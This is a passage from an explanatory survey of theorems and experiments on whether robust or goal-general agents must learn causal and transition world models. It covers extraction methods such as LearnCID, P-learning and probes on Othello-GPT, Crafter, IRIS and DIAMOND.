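The theorem requires the agent to do well under every mixture of local interventions on every chance variable, including the hidden ones. Richens and Everitt expect agents with narrower robustness to still have some causal knowledge, but a less complete model. The guessing task supports this. If the agent did well only under do(X=0) and do(X=1), its change of guess would still show that X influences Y. The tester would learn only that the probabilities lie on opposite sides of 0.5, not their exact values.

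Another objection is that the tester tells the agent which intervention has occurred. *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"*, a post that explains the proof, calls this unnatural. Real agents have to detect changes with their senses, which are part of the world, whereas the agent in the theorem also receives information from outside the world.

Sometimes the assumption is realistic. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a particular treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment and has to make good decisions without first experimenting on the new patients.

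For other cases, they reply that adapting to a change without being told about it is harder than adapting to an announced one. An agent that can adapt without the announcement could ignore it, so the theorem applies to that agent too. This argument is valid, but such an agent may not exist. In the guessing task, an agent that observes nothing cannot know whether someone has set Y to 0 or to 1, so no policy does well in both cases. An agent with sensors has the same problem with any change that its observations don't reveal.

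### A table that passes the test

Richens and Everitt call the robust policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that anyone who has the policy can use it to answer the same questions about associations and interventions as they could with the model. This doesn't imply that the agent stores such a model or uses it to choose actions.

The first section made this point with a huge table, and the guessing task shows it in detail. Suppose an agent stores a much longer version of the table of guesses above and looks up each answer. From the flip between q = 0.60 and q = 0.65, a tester can work out that p is between about 0.77 and 0.83. But no entry in the table represents p, and nothing in it corresponds to an arrow from X to Y. Changing one entry would change only one guess. If the agent instead stored p and calculated its guesses from it, changing p would move the flip point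 and change every guess between the old and new points.

The *Illustrated Summary* makes the same objection and compares the theorem with a classic result about betting. If a person's bets satisfy certain axioms, an observer can construct a utility function that the person acts as if maximising, even if the person doesn't have that function in mind.

The post also points out that the recovered model depends on the tester's choice of variables. Questioning the same person or language model first about sodium intake and blood pressure, then about diet and life expectancy, would produce two different causal models, and there would be no special reason to regard either as the one in the agent's head. The post therefore suggests treating the result as the causal beliefs that the agent's behaviour implies, given the tester's variables.

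This objection seems right, but a plain table is an unlikely explanation for robustness in a large environment. Each binary variable allows four local interventions, counting the one that leaves it unchanged. Twenty variables therefore allow 4²⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) combinations, not counting mixtures. A causal model of the same variables needs at most 160 probabilities if each variable has no more than three direct causes. An agent that handles combinations it has never encountered must compute its answers from something more compact than a table. A causal model is one possibility, but the theorem doesn't show that the agent's method resembles one, so researchers would still have to look inside the network.

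For some purposes, the model only needs to be recoverable. Richens and Everitt suggest that robust agents could help scientists understand systems, such as plasmas, that AI can control or predict but people don't yet fully understand. Scientists could study the recovered model whether or not the agent used it.

### Comparison with the good regulator theorem

In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem, named for their claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A regulator is anything that keeps a system in a desired condition, such as a thermostat. People have long cited the theorem as evidence that competent agents need models.

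Richens and Everitt note that the theorem is much weaker than this slogan. It shows only that there is an optimal regulator whose action is a deterministic function of the system's state. That function can be trivial. For example, if a heater does best by always staying on, the function is "always on", which contains no information about the room.

The newer theorem excludes this case by assuming that the best policy changes with the environment. It also requires the agent to handle interventions, so the policy must carry information about causes as well as states. Richens and Everitt describe their result as a more precise, causal version of the good regulator theorem, which seems fair. But both theorems relate a regulator's behaviour to the system it controls, so neither shows what is inside the regulator.

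### When actions change the world

Richens and Everitt assumed that decisions do not affect the environment, which excludes most reinforcement learning. They expected that later work could remove this assumption, because it mainly simplified their proofs. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) then proved that robust agents must also learn a causal model when their actions change the world. "Mediation" in the title means that the decision affects the utility through other variables.

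The workshop paper *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) illustrates this with a lawn sprinkler. The month affects the chance of rain, and both rain and the sprinkler make the grass wet. The agent knows the month and decides whether to turn on the sprinkler. Its utility rewards wet grass but penalises using the sprinkler.

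Their algorithm, LearnCID, recovers the graph one variable at a time:

1. Pick a variable with a known path to the utility, starting as close to the utility as possible.
2. Set the variables outside that path to fixed values.
3. Mix in a second intervention that calls for a different decision, and find the point where the agent's decision flips.
4. Use the flip point and the probabilities already known along the path to calculate the chosen variable's probability.
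5. Change one of the fixed variables and repeat. If the probability changes, that variable is a direct cause.
6. Move on to the next variable upstream.

In the paper's worked example, the decision affects a variable B, which may in turn affect A, and the agent earns a reward if its decision matches A. Setting B from outside cuts the decision's influence on A, so the agent faces the same problem as in the guessing task. When B is set to 0, the agent's decision flips at q = 5/7, or about 0.714, which implies that A is 0 with probability 0.7. The probability that A is 0 drops to 0.1 when B is set to 1, so B causes A.

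The algorithm requires an optimal agent, a known utility function, and a task in which no decision is best in every situation. The tester also needs to know which variables the decision affects directly, what else affects them, and with what probabilities. In the sprinkler example, the tester has to supply the effects of rain and the sprinkler on the grass, and the algorithm can then recover the effect of the month on rain. This seriously limits the algorithm as a test of whether an agent knows what its actions cause, because the tester has to supply the most immediate effects of the action rather than recover them from the agent's behavior.

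The version for tasks with several steps partly avoids this problem by treating the previous step's action as another chance variable. A tester can then intervene on that action and learn how it changed the current state, and needs to know in advance only the effects that occur within the same step as the decision. Given all these probabilities, the tester can calculate the transition model.

This works most simply when the same rules apply at every step. Ceriscioli and Mohan give the example of a farm where irrigation makes the soil wetter in the dry season but has little effect in the rainy season, when the soil is already saturated. A tester who looked at only two rainy days would conclude that irrigation has no effect on soil moisture. The method also keeps only the current step's reward, so it doesn't directly fit an agent that accepts a loss now for a larger gain later.

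If several agents share an environment, a tester can recover the causal model by querying one robust agent while the others follow fixed policies, then use the model to calculate the best policies for all of them. In the worst case, the algorithm's complexity grows exponentially with the number of variables, so it would be impractical for large environments without further knowledge of the causal graph.

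The workshop paper covers only optimal agents, but real agents make mistakes. *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents* (Ceriscioli, 2026), a research plan, lists learning the causal beliefs of suboptimal agents as a goal for future work. An agent's mistakes could make its beliefs more interesting to recover, since a wrong belief might explain the mistakes.

### Agents that have to recognise their environment

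An agent that isn't told which environment it is in has to infer this from its past observations and actions. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies what such an agent needs to keep in memory. In the paper's setting, the agent compresses its history into a memory state, and its policy chooses actions based on that state and the current goal.

Suppose two buildings have identical-looking junctions. In one building only the left exit leads to a reward, and in the other only the right exit does. A sign at the entrance shows which building the agent is in. An agent that does nearly as well as possible in both buildings must usually reach the junction with a different memory in each, because identical memories would lead to the same choice.

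Their first theorem puts a number on this difference:

TV ≥ 1 − η₁ − η₂, where η = ε / (ργᵗg) for each building

TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the agent's memory states at the junction have the same distribution in both buildings and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. The agent's loss compared with the best possible policy is at most ε, and ρ is the minimum probability that a near-optimal agent reaches the junction. γᵗ is the discount on rewards by the time the agent gets there, and g is the difference in value between the right and wrong exits. If ρ = 1, γᵗ = 0.9, g = 1 and ε = 0.09, then both η values are 0.1 and TV is at least 0.8. Someone who saw only the memory state could then in principle identify the building at least 90% of the time.

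Unlike the theorems about policies, this result concerns the agent's internal state, and the information it identifies has to affect the agent's choice. That information still falls well short of a causal model. One remembered bit is enough for the junction, and the agent doesn't have to know why an exit fails. An agent that recorded its entire history without interpreting it would also satisfy the theorem. If two environments require the same actions, the agent doesn't need to tell them apart.

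To get from memory to a model of what actions do, Yamin and colleagues also require the memory to be sufficient to predict the value of each action for a range of additional goals. They prove that one can then approximately decode the probabilities of the next state from the memory. For example, if a goal gives a reward of 1 for landing on a particular square at the next step, the value of an action is the probability that it leads there. This makes the result easy to understand, but the condition comes close to assuming the conclusion. The next section covers a related theorem that starts instead from an agent that can reach many goals in one fixed environment.

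Designers can also give an agent an explicit causal model and let it infer the change. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) represents possible changes as interventions on the model and has the planner track the probability of each combination of state and change. It mainly shows that a standard type of planning algorithm still works in this setting. A causal model can therefore help an agent adapt to changes it isn't told about, at least if the model covers the kinds of change that occur.

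### Why fragile agents are consistent with the theorem

The theorem applies to agents that are already robust and doesn't predict that training will produce them, so the Atari agents that failed when researchers changed their games are not counterexamples. Richens and Everitt argue that rewards across many environments give an agent an incentive to learn a causal model, but that the agent cannot learn one if its training data don't determine the model.

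Failure also doesn't prove that an agent lacks causal knowledge, because the agent may have the correct model without acting on it. The chess network, for example, found winning moves and then played others.

An agent may also have only part of the model. Suppose an agent in the guessing task knows that Y is 1 with probability 0.8 when X is 1, but wrongly assumes that X makes no difference to Y. It guesses optimally when someone sets X to 1. When someone sets X to 0, it still guesses 1 and is right 30% of the time, compared with 70% for the best guess. Its regret of 0.4 exceeds any tight bound, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, even though one of its two beliefs about Y is correct.

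## Extracting a transition model from goal-reaching policies and value functions

The theorem about robust agents concerns environments that change. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for the many agents that stay in one environment and receive different goals there. If such an agent can reach enough multi-step goals, anyone who knows the goals and sees its choices can compute the environment's transition probabilities.

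### Two plans and a first step

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions, and fixed transition probabilities. The agent sees the full state and can reach any state from any other. Its policy is deterministic and takes a goal as an extra input.

A goal is a chain of conditions or a set of alternative chains. A condition might be "eventually reach this state and take this action" or "be in that state at the next step". The depth of a goal is the number of conditions in its longest chain. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is the agent's failure rate.

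Suppose that pushing a stiff door opens it with probability P, and that the door swings shut after each push. A tester wants to find P from a robot's choices alone, and gives it a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- Step left, then push the door N times and have it open at most k times.
- Step right, then push the door N times and have it open more than k times.

The first step only commits the robot to a plan and doesn't affect the door, so the tester can see which plan the robot prefers without watching the pushes. The robot can always get back to the door, so its best chance of success under each plan depends only on P, N and k. The number of openings follows a binomial distribution. With ten pushes and P = 0.7, the chances are as follows.

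| k | At most k openings | More than k openings | Best first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

The tester raises k until the robot switches from right to left. If the robot switches at k*, the tester estimates P as (k* − ½)/N, which is 0.65 here. With 100 pushes, the best robot would switch at k* = 70, and the estimate would be 0.695.

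A less capable robot may switch too early or too late, but only where the two chances are fairly close. With δ = 0.5, it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, which gives estimates from 0.55 to 0.75. The tester can obtain the whole transition model by repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state.

In the previous section's guessing task, the tester found a probability by mixing in a second intervention until the agent's guess flipped. Here the tester adjusts the goal and leaves the environment unchanged.

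### How accurate the recovered model is

Each push adds two conditions to the chain, one for making the push and one for its result. With the first step, N pushes make a goal of depth n = 2N + 1. Richens and colleagues prove that the error of the estimate P̂ is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, goals of depth 11 (five pushes) give a bound of √(0.5/9), or about 0.24. Goals of depth 101 (50 pushes) give √(0.5/90), or about 0.07.

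Longer goals can make up for poor performance. An agent with δ = 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but its bound is also 0.07 at depth 901. With hundreds of pushes, one of the two plans is almost certain to fail for nearly every value of k, and even a poor agent has to avoid it.

The theorem requires much less knowledge of rare events than of common ones. If an event has probability P = 0.01, the error bound at depth 101 with δ = 0.1 is 0.015, which is larger than P. An agent could treat such an event as impossible and still meet the theorem's conditions.

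Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the method, which compares runs of successes with runs of failures. For example, an agent that knows the door opens with probability 0.7 should prefer to bet on ten openings in a row over three failures in a row, but not over two. The test environment had 20 states and five actions, and each action had at most five possible results in each state. The agents were trained on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

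| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Beyond depth 50, longer goals hardly helped, presumably because most of the remaining error came from what the agents had got wrong. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The method still worked well because their average failure rate was low.

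However, these agents were model-based, so each learned an explicit model from its experience and planned with it, although the extraction method used only the agents' choices. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model from a policy built on one, but not that a model-free agent would learn a policy from which a model can be recovered.

### Agents that look only one step ahead

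The theorem does not cover goals of depth 1, so Richens and colleagues studied these separately. They call an agent myopic if it pursues only goals that it must achieve immediately after its first action. They prove that even a perfect myopic agent's choices cannot be used to bound any transition probability.

Suppose that the chance of each result in a state is the same for every action. Every choice is then equally good, whatever those chances are, so any pattern of choices is compatible with any value of P from 0 to 1.

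A myopic agent's choices reveal how actions compare. If a perfect myopic agent pushes the door instead of pulling it, pushing must be at least as likely to work. The agent needs to know only which action is best, whereas the robot with the either-or goals has to know roughly how often a push works.

### How much a policy for one goal reveals

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, measure how much an observer learns from an agent with a single reward function. The observer initially regards all possible transition probabilities as equally likely, then learns which policy is optimal. If the environment has n states and m actions, this provides exactly

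n log₂ m bits

of information about the environment. There are mⁿ deterministic policies that depend only on the current state. Swapping the effects of two actions in a state turns an environment where one policy is best into an environment where another is best, so each policy is optimal in an equal share of environments. Learning the optimal policy therefore narrows the possibilities by a factor of mⁿ. The result holds for any reward that depends on the state and isn't the same everywhere.

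With 20 states and five actions, the policy provides about 46 bits of information. The transition model has 1,900 independent probabilities, so the policy leaves most of it undetermined.

The formula also applies to agents that maximise reward only one step ahead, if they might start in any state. This is compatible with the result about myopic agents, because learning that pushing is better than pulling makes high values of P more likely without excluding low ones.

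Writing down the policy also takes exactly n log₂ m bits, because it specifies one of m actions for each of n states. An agent consisting only of a list of the best actions would therefore satisfy the result. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the form of the agent's knowledge, and the result doesn't show that the agent can predict what will happen next.

They also criticise the goals in the earlier theorem as unnatural. This seems fair, since few designers would train a robot to get a door open at most seven times out of ten. Richens and colleagues had already argued that the proof needs only a small set of such goals and that other kinds of task would probably work too.

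### Can any behaviour be fitted with a model?

The classic result about betting in the previous section is a representation theorem. In the statistician Leonard Savage's version, the observer finds beliefs as well as a utility function that would produce the person's choices, and those beliefs may be false. A sceptic could object that extracting a model from a policy is the same kind of exercise. One might even find beliefs and a utility function to match a policy that acts at random, although acting at random requires no knowledge.

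Richens and colleagues reply that their theorem assumes the agent succeeds at known goals, rather than starting from arbitrary behaviour. A policy that acts at random would not succeed often enough to qualify. The theorem also limits how far the recovered probabilities can be from the real ones. They add that representation theorems usually concern one-step choices, and that their own result shows an agent doesn't need a transition model for these.

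The reply answers the objection but makes the conclusion depend entirely on the agent's competence. The algorithm produces an estimate for any policy, including a bad one. If a robot always steps right, the estimate for ten pushes is 0.95 whatever the door does. The output is evidence about the agent only if someone has checked how well the agent performs or compared the recovered model with the real environment.

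Richens and colleagues also describe a version that recovers the agent's own beliefs, right or wrong. It assumes that the agent acts almost optimally according to its own model, rather than that it succeeds in the real world. This version could help explain an agent's mistakes, but it can't show that the agent has a model, because it already assumes the agent has one.

Like the theorem for changing environments, this one shows that a model is recoverable, not that the network represents it, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. Their conclusion that there is no "model-free path to general agents" concerns what a finished policy must contain, not how it is trained. Model-free training could in principle produce a policy that contains all the necessary information.

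### Agents that choose at random or can't see everything

The original theorem covers only deterministic agents. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that sometimes choose at random, provided that δ is below 1/2. A robot that tosses a coin between the two plans, and can carry out either, always does at least half as well as the best possible robot. Meeting a looser limit would therefore reveal nothing, as with random guesses in the guessing task.

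Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, also allows random choices, and requires only that the agent's regret is low on average over the test goals. The argument treats each either-or goal as a bet. If the better plan succeeds with probability ½ + m and the worse one with ½ − m, an agent that picks the worse plan with probability w has a regret of

w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

as a share of the best possible success rate. In the table above, the chances at k = 8 are 0.85 and 0.15. A robot that picks the worse plan there one time in ten has a regret of about 0.08. Low average regret therefore limits how often an agent can choose badly when one plan is much better. Mistakes between nearly equal plans cost little, so the regret places few limits on them.

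To estimate P, the tester adds up the robot's probabilities of stepping right for all values of k, subtracts ½ and divides by N. The bound on the average error has one part that shrinks as N grows and another that doesn't, which is always larger than the average regret. The second part remains because an agent can have low average regret and still have no information about a few transitions, and testing it on longer goals won't change that. The original theorem requires an agent to do reasonably well on every goal, so the error shrinks towards zero as the goals get longer.

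A further problem arises when the agent sees only part of the state. Nayebi considers such an agent betting on whether an event will follow a sequence of actions. If the agent only has to say whether the event is more likely than not, it gives the same answer for a probability of 0.6 as for 0.9. Nayebi proves that even the correct answers to all such questions may not determine the probabilities.

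The remedy is to offer the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. Suppose a tester offers ten lotteries with chances of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. An agent that thinks the event has a probability of 0.6 prefers the event to the first six lotteries, and one that thinks the probability is 0.9 prefers it to the first nine. With K lotteries and average regret δ̄, the mean squared error of the estimate is at most

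2δ̄ + 1/(4K²)

With ten lotteries, the typical error is at most 0.05 for a perfect agent and 0.15 for one with an average regret of 0.01.

Nayebi also proves that such agents need memory, as Yamin and colleagues did for the two buildings with identical junctions. If two histories end with the same observation, but an event has a probability of at least 0.8 after one and at most 0.2 after the other, an agent whose memory doesn't distinguish the histories has an average regret of at least 0.375 across them.

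### Causal questions that the model can't answer

The recovered probabilities describe what happens when the agent takes an action. If the agent's choice of action amounts to an intervention, they describe the effects of do(action). They leave out two kinds of causal knowledge.

The transition model generally doesn't determine the answers to counterfactual questions. Nayebi proves this with two simple systems, which one can picture as machines that each have two buttons, a lamp and a hidden coin toss. In the first, the lamp lights on heads whichever button the agent presses. In the second, button A lights it on heads and button B lights it on tails. In both machines, each button lights the lamp half the time, so they have the same transition model.

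Suppose the agent presses A and the lamp lights, so the coin must have landed heads. Pressing B would also have lit the lamp in the first machine, but not in the second. An agent could reach every goal equally well in both machines without knowing which one it had. This problem does not arise if every action has a fixed result, as in Sokoban, because the transition model then also determines what would have happened after a different move.

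The model also doesn't identify causal links between parts of the same state. Suppose pressing a button leaves two dials either both high or both low, with equal probability. The first dial might drive the second, or the second might drive the first, and the difference matters only when someone holds one dial still. The transition model is the same in both cases, so an agent can plan for any goal without knowing which is true.

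Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a new environment requires strictly more causal knowledge than reaching new goals in a familiar one. In the lever example from the first section, an agent could have a perfect model of every state it can reach without knowing whether the light or the tone makes the lever work.

### Why Q-values can determine the dynamics

A network that outputs Q-values estimates how good each action is, which is more information than the best action alone. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) shows that the Q-values for enough different reward functions determine the transition model.

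One reward function is often not enough to recover the transition model. In a maze where only the exit brings a reward, the value of a square depends on how many steps it is from the exit. If two squares are equally far away, the Q-values can't show which of them an action leads to. The Q-values for another goal elsewhere in the maze may distinguish them.

The Bellman equation makes this precise. For a goal g, the value of action a in state s is

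Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × M(s′, g)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and M(s′, g) is the reward on reaching s′ plus the discounted value of continuing from there. Given the agent's Q-values, its policy and the reward functions, only the transition probabilities are unknown, and each goal provides one linear equation for them.

Suppose an action can lead to A, B or C, which are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 for the first goal. If the action's Q-value is 0.5, it might always lead to B, or it might lead to A and C half the time each. For a second goal, B is worth 1 and A and C are worth 0, so a Q-value of 0.2 means that the action leads to B with probability 0.2. The Q-value for the first goal then implies a probability of 0.4 for A, which leaves 0.4 for C.

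The number of goals required depends on how random the environment is:

- If every action has a fixed result, a single goal is enough for almost all reward functions. The maze is an exception because many squares have equal values, but adding small random rewards would remove the ties.
- If actions can have any number of possible results, the theorem requires at least as many goals as there are states.
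- If each action has at most N possible results, N − 1 suitable goals are enough when someone already knows which results are possible, and 2N − 1 when nobody does.

Letcher and colleagues also prove that one goal is not enough in general, even if the agent learns Q-values for many policies and discount factors. This is true even with only four states.

### P-learning

Q-learning adjusts Q-values until they fit the environment. The extraction method, P-learning, keeps the agent's Q-values fixed and adjusts a model of the environment until it fits them:

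1. Start with a guess at the transition model.
2. Pick a state, an action and a goal, and use the model to predict the next state.
3. Add the reward there to the discounted value that the agent assigns to continuing from there.
4. Compare the result with the agent's Q-value for the original action.
5. Adjust the model to reduce the squared difference, and repeat.

P-learning finds the true transition probabilities if the Q-values are exact and the goals determine the model. If the goals don't determine the model, the result depends partly on the initial guess.

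Letcher and colleagues first tried this in FourRooms, a small grid of connected rooms. When moves had fixed results, one goal was enough to recover the transition model almost perfectly. It took four goals with random wind and 20 with random teleporting.

They then trained agents on Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. The agents learned to move the fingertip to four positions, and their rewards never depended directly on the joints' speed. The extracted model was very accurate, with a normalised squared error of 0.00012, whereas the agent's Q-values had an error of 0.57. A possible explanation is that P-learning depends on how the values of successive states relate to each other, and the agent could learn these relationships correctly even while the values were wrong.

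To test the model, the team trained new policies entirely inside it and then ran them in the real simulator. These policies were nearly optimal at reaching a fingertip position twice as far out as any training goal, a particular pair of joint angles, and a particular pair of joint velocities. The Q-values therefore contained velocity information useful for a kind of goal the agent had never had. The original agent could not use this information for such a goal by itself, and doing so required P-learning and a new round of training.

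In MountainCar, the team trained one agent on four position goals and another on four velocity goals. The model extracted from the position agent was accurate enough for planning how to reach a given speed, climb the hill without going too fast, and take the shortest path to either of two places. The one from the velocity agent was almost identical.

### Whether the model comes from the agent

Four goals are far fewer than the theory requires for a continuous environment such as Reacher. Many models might therefore fit the Q-values equally well, and the extraction method may have produced a realistic one because of its own biases, such as a bias towards smooth functions. Richens and colleagues raise a similar concern about probes, since it can be unclear whether the model was in the agent, the probe or both.

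In MountainCar, the two extracted models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the real dynamics, so they shared most of their errors. Letcher and colleagues take this similarity as a sign that agents with very different goals can learn similar models. But the shared errors could also come from something else the two runs had in common, such as the extraction method.

Among Reacher agents with networks of different sizes, those that performed better on their training goals yielded more accurate extracted models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between return and model error. This suggests that the model's accuracy depends heavily on the agent, since the agent's ability should have made much less difference if the extraction method had supplied most of the model.

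These experiments also fill a gap left by the experiment with model-based agents, because the agents here were not trained to predict the next state. However, the experiments cover only small, fully observable environments. P-learning requires Q-values, which many agents don't compute, and Letcher and colleagues have not tested it on very large finite-state environments.

### What a critic learned in Crafter

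The critic in PPO is a harder case because it estimates future reward for a single reward function. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, October 2026) examines a critic trained on Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent earns 1 point the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or a diamond, and gains or loses 0.1 points when its health changes.

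The team edited only one or two features of a game state and plotted how the critic's estimate changed. They also counted how often the estimates followed the order expected from the game's rules. For example, a player can collect a diamond only with an iron pickaxe, so a state with both should be worth more than a state with only one or neither. The team left out states in which the agent already had the materials to make the pickaxe.

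| Expected pattern | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| A diamond with an iron pickaxe is worth more than either alone or neither | 95.61% |
| Iron with a stone pickaxe is worth more than either alone or neither | 87.67% |
| A ripe plant is worth more than an unripe one | 99.31% |
| Nearby water adds most value when health and water are both low | 82.25% |
| Nearby food adds most value when health and food are both low | 83.24% |

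These results are clearly better than chance, because four estimates in random order would satisfy the diamond pattern only a quarter of the time. The results also rule out the possibility that the critic just adds some value whenever a diamond is in view.

Naderi and colleagues conclude that the critic has a world model, but the evidence for this is fairly weak. In training, a visible diamond often led to a reward soon afterwards if the agent had an iron pickaxe, and never did if the agent had no way to get one. A critic could learn to value the combination of diamond and pickaxe without being able to predict the next state. Any accurate estimate of future reward would also show the expected patterns. Nobody extracted transition probabilities from this critic, and the results of Letcher and colleagues suggest that values for one reward function would not generally determine these probabilities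 in a game with random events.

The tests also don't show what the actor uses to choose actions, which may differ from what the critic has learned, as it did in CoinRun.

The team also found that the critic's estimates fell as the agent's inventory filled up, which suggests that the critic relied on a shortcut. To test this, the team swapped inventories between states from early and late in the game. The late inventory lowered the estimate in both states in 89.1% of the pairs. Naderi and colleagues take this as evidence that the critic had learned that the game offers a limited amount of reward.

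A full inventory normally means that the agent has already collected most of the rewards. The critic had no memory and had to estimate progress from the current observation, so the inventory was a sensible clue during ordinary play. But if someone handed the agent a stone pickaxe, the remaining reward would not fall, because the agent could still earn the point for making its first one. The critic valued an inventory that someone else had filled as if the agent had earned it.

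## Causal structure in networks trained to predict

An agent trained for reward has to learn only the parts of its environment that affect its reward. Training a network to predict what comes next penalizes errors about any part of the environment, so it pushes the network to learn the rest as well. But the network may never act, in which case its training data include only what happened to occur.

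### A board worked out from lists of moves

In the board game Othello, a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only the names of the squares played and learned to predict the next one. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was only 0.02% when the team removed all games with one of the four opening moves from the training data.

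The team then probed the network for the state of the board. Nonlinear probes classified squares as black, white or empty with an error as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. The error of linear probes never fell below 20%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that this result depended on the labels, and that linear probes work well if they classify discs by whether they belong to the player about to move instead of by colour. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and concluded that all of them learned the board layout.

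To test whether the network used its representation of the board, Li, Hopkins and colleagues adjusted its activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. They repeated the edit in each later layer, since information from before the edit would otherwise partly restore the original board. The predicted moves changed to match the altered board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear edits also work. These edits made newly legal moves more likely and newly illegal moves less likely.

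These edits show that the network uses a representation of the current state. They are much weaker evidence that it represents what a move does, because legality depends only on the current board, and a network can pass the test by mapping that board to a list of legal squares. Othello-GPT presumably encodes something about the effects of moves, since it has to compute the board from the move sequence. One could test this by flipping a disc in the activations, playing several more moves, and checking whether the network then flips the right discs on the altered board.

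Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, looked for causal structure more directly. They derived a way to use a transformer's attention to obtain a causal graph and a confidence score for each sequence of moves. When this score was high, a network trained on games that people played to win was more likely to predict legal moves in random games. This association doesn't show that the graph produces the legal moves.

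### What carries over to a new task

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested networks by how they learn something new. Their inductive-bias probe works like this:

1. Choose a candidate description of the state, such as the Othello board.
2. Assign each state a random label, 0 or 1.
3. Fine-tune the network on a few labelled examples.
4. Record its answers on other inputs, and repeat with new labels.

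If the network has learned the board, it should give the same output for two games that reach the same board by different moves, which Vafa and colleagues call respecting state. It should often give different outputs for games that reach different boards, which they call distinguishing state. Both measures are necessary because a network that always outputs 1 respects state perfectly without distinguishing any states.

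The Othello networks failed the test because their answers tended to follow the set of legal next moves, which different boards can share, instead of the board itself. This is compatible with the successful probes and edits, because a network can use the board to work out its prediction while fine-tuning relies more on the set of legal moves, which the network originally learned to output. The test therefore measures which features the network most readily reuses, and it may miss others that are present.

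Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits. The model predicted paths accurately, even in solar systems outside its training data. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet, but its predictions were poor. The force law that best fitted its answers was nonsensical and changed from one set of solar systems to another.

This task may have been harder than it sounds because a planet's mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun. A network can therefore predict the path well without representing the mass, which the force depends on. But missing masses would affect only the size of the force, so they don't explain why the network's answers implied the wrong relationship between force and distance. The network had apparently learned to continue orbits without learning a general rule for the force that bends them.

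### Probing IRIS and DIAMOND

Othello-GPT predicts moves, whereas a world model in reinforcement learning predicts what an agent will see after it acts. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) examines two such models on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS compresses each frame into a four-by-four grid of tokens and uses a transformer to predict the next tokens. DIAMOND generates the next frame by gradually removing noise from an image.

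Zhang trained linear and nonlinear probes on 10,000 frames from each game. The table gives the best results for Breakout as R², where 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and negative values are worse.

| | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| IRIS, linear | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| IRIS, nonlinear | 0.91 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
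| DIAMOND, linear | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DIAMOND, nonlinear | 0.91 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Nonlinear probes outscored linear ones by at most 0.06 for IRIS and 0.10 for DIAMOND, and by at most 0.03 in Pong. Zhang concludes that both models represent the game state approximately linearly. This holds for the best layers, but in one of DIAMOND's later layers a linear probe for the ball scored −0.27 and a nonlinear one scored 0.91.

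The perfect probe results for the paddle and the game score are little evidence of what the models learned, because probes on the raw pixels did just as well. The results for the ball do reflect learning, but in IRIS most of it happened in the component that compresses images. A probe on that component already reached 0.83, and the transformer, which does the predicting, added only 0.02.

Zhang then shifted the activations in IRIS's fifth layer along the probes' directions and measured how much the predicted tokens changed. Larger shifts produced larger changes, with correlations of about 0.97 for the ball's two coordinates and the paddle. Zhang takes this as confirmation that the model uses these representations, but the correlation is weak support, since a larger disturbance in almost any direction should change a network's output more. Zhang reports no comparison with shifts in random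 directions, which sometimes changed the agent's route in Sokoban. The measure also doesn't distinguish between kinds of change, so the correlation could have been just as high if a shift meant to move the ball right had moved it left or blurred the paddle.

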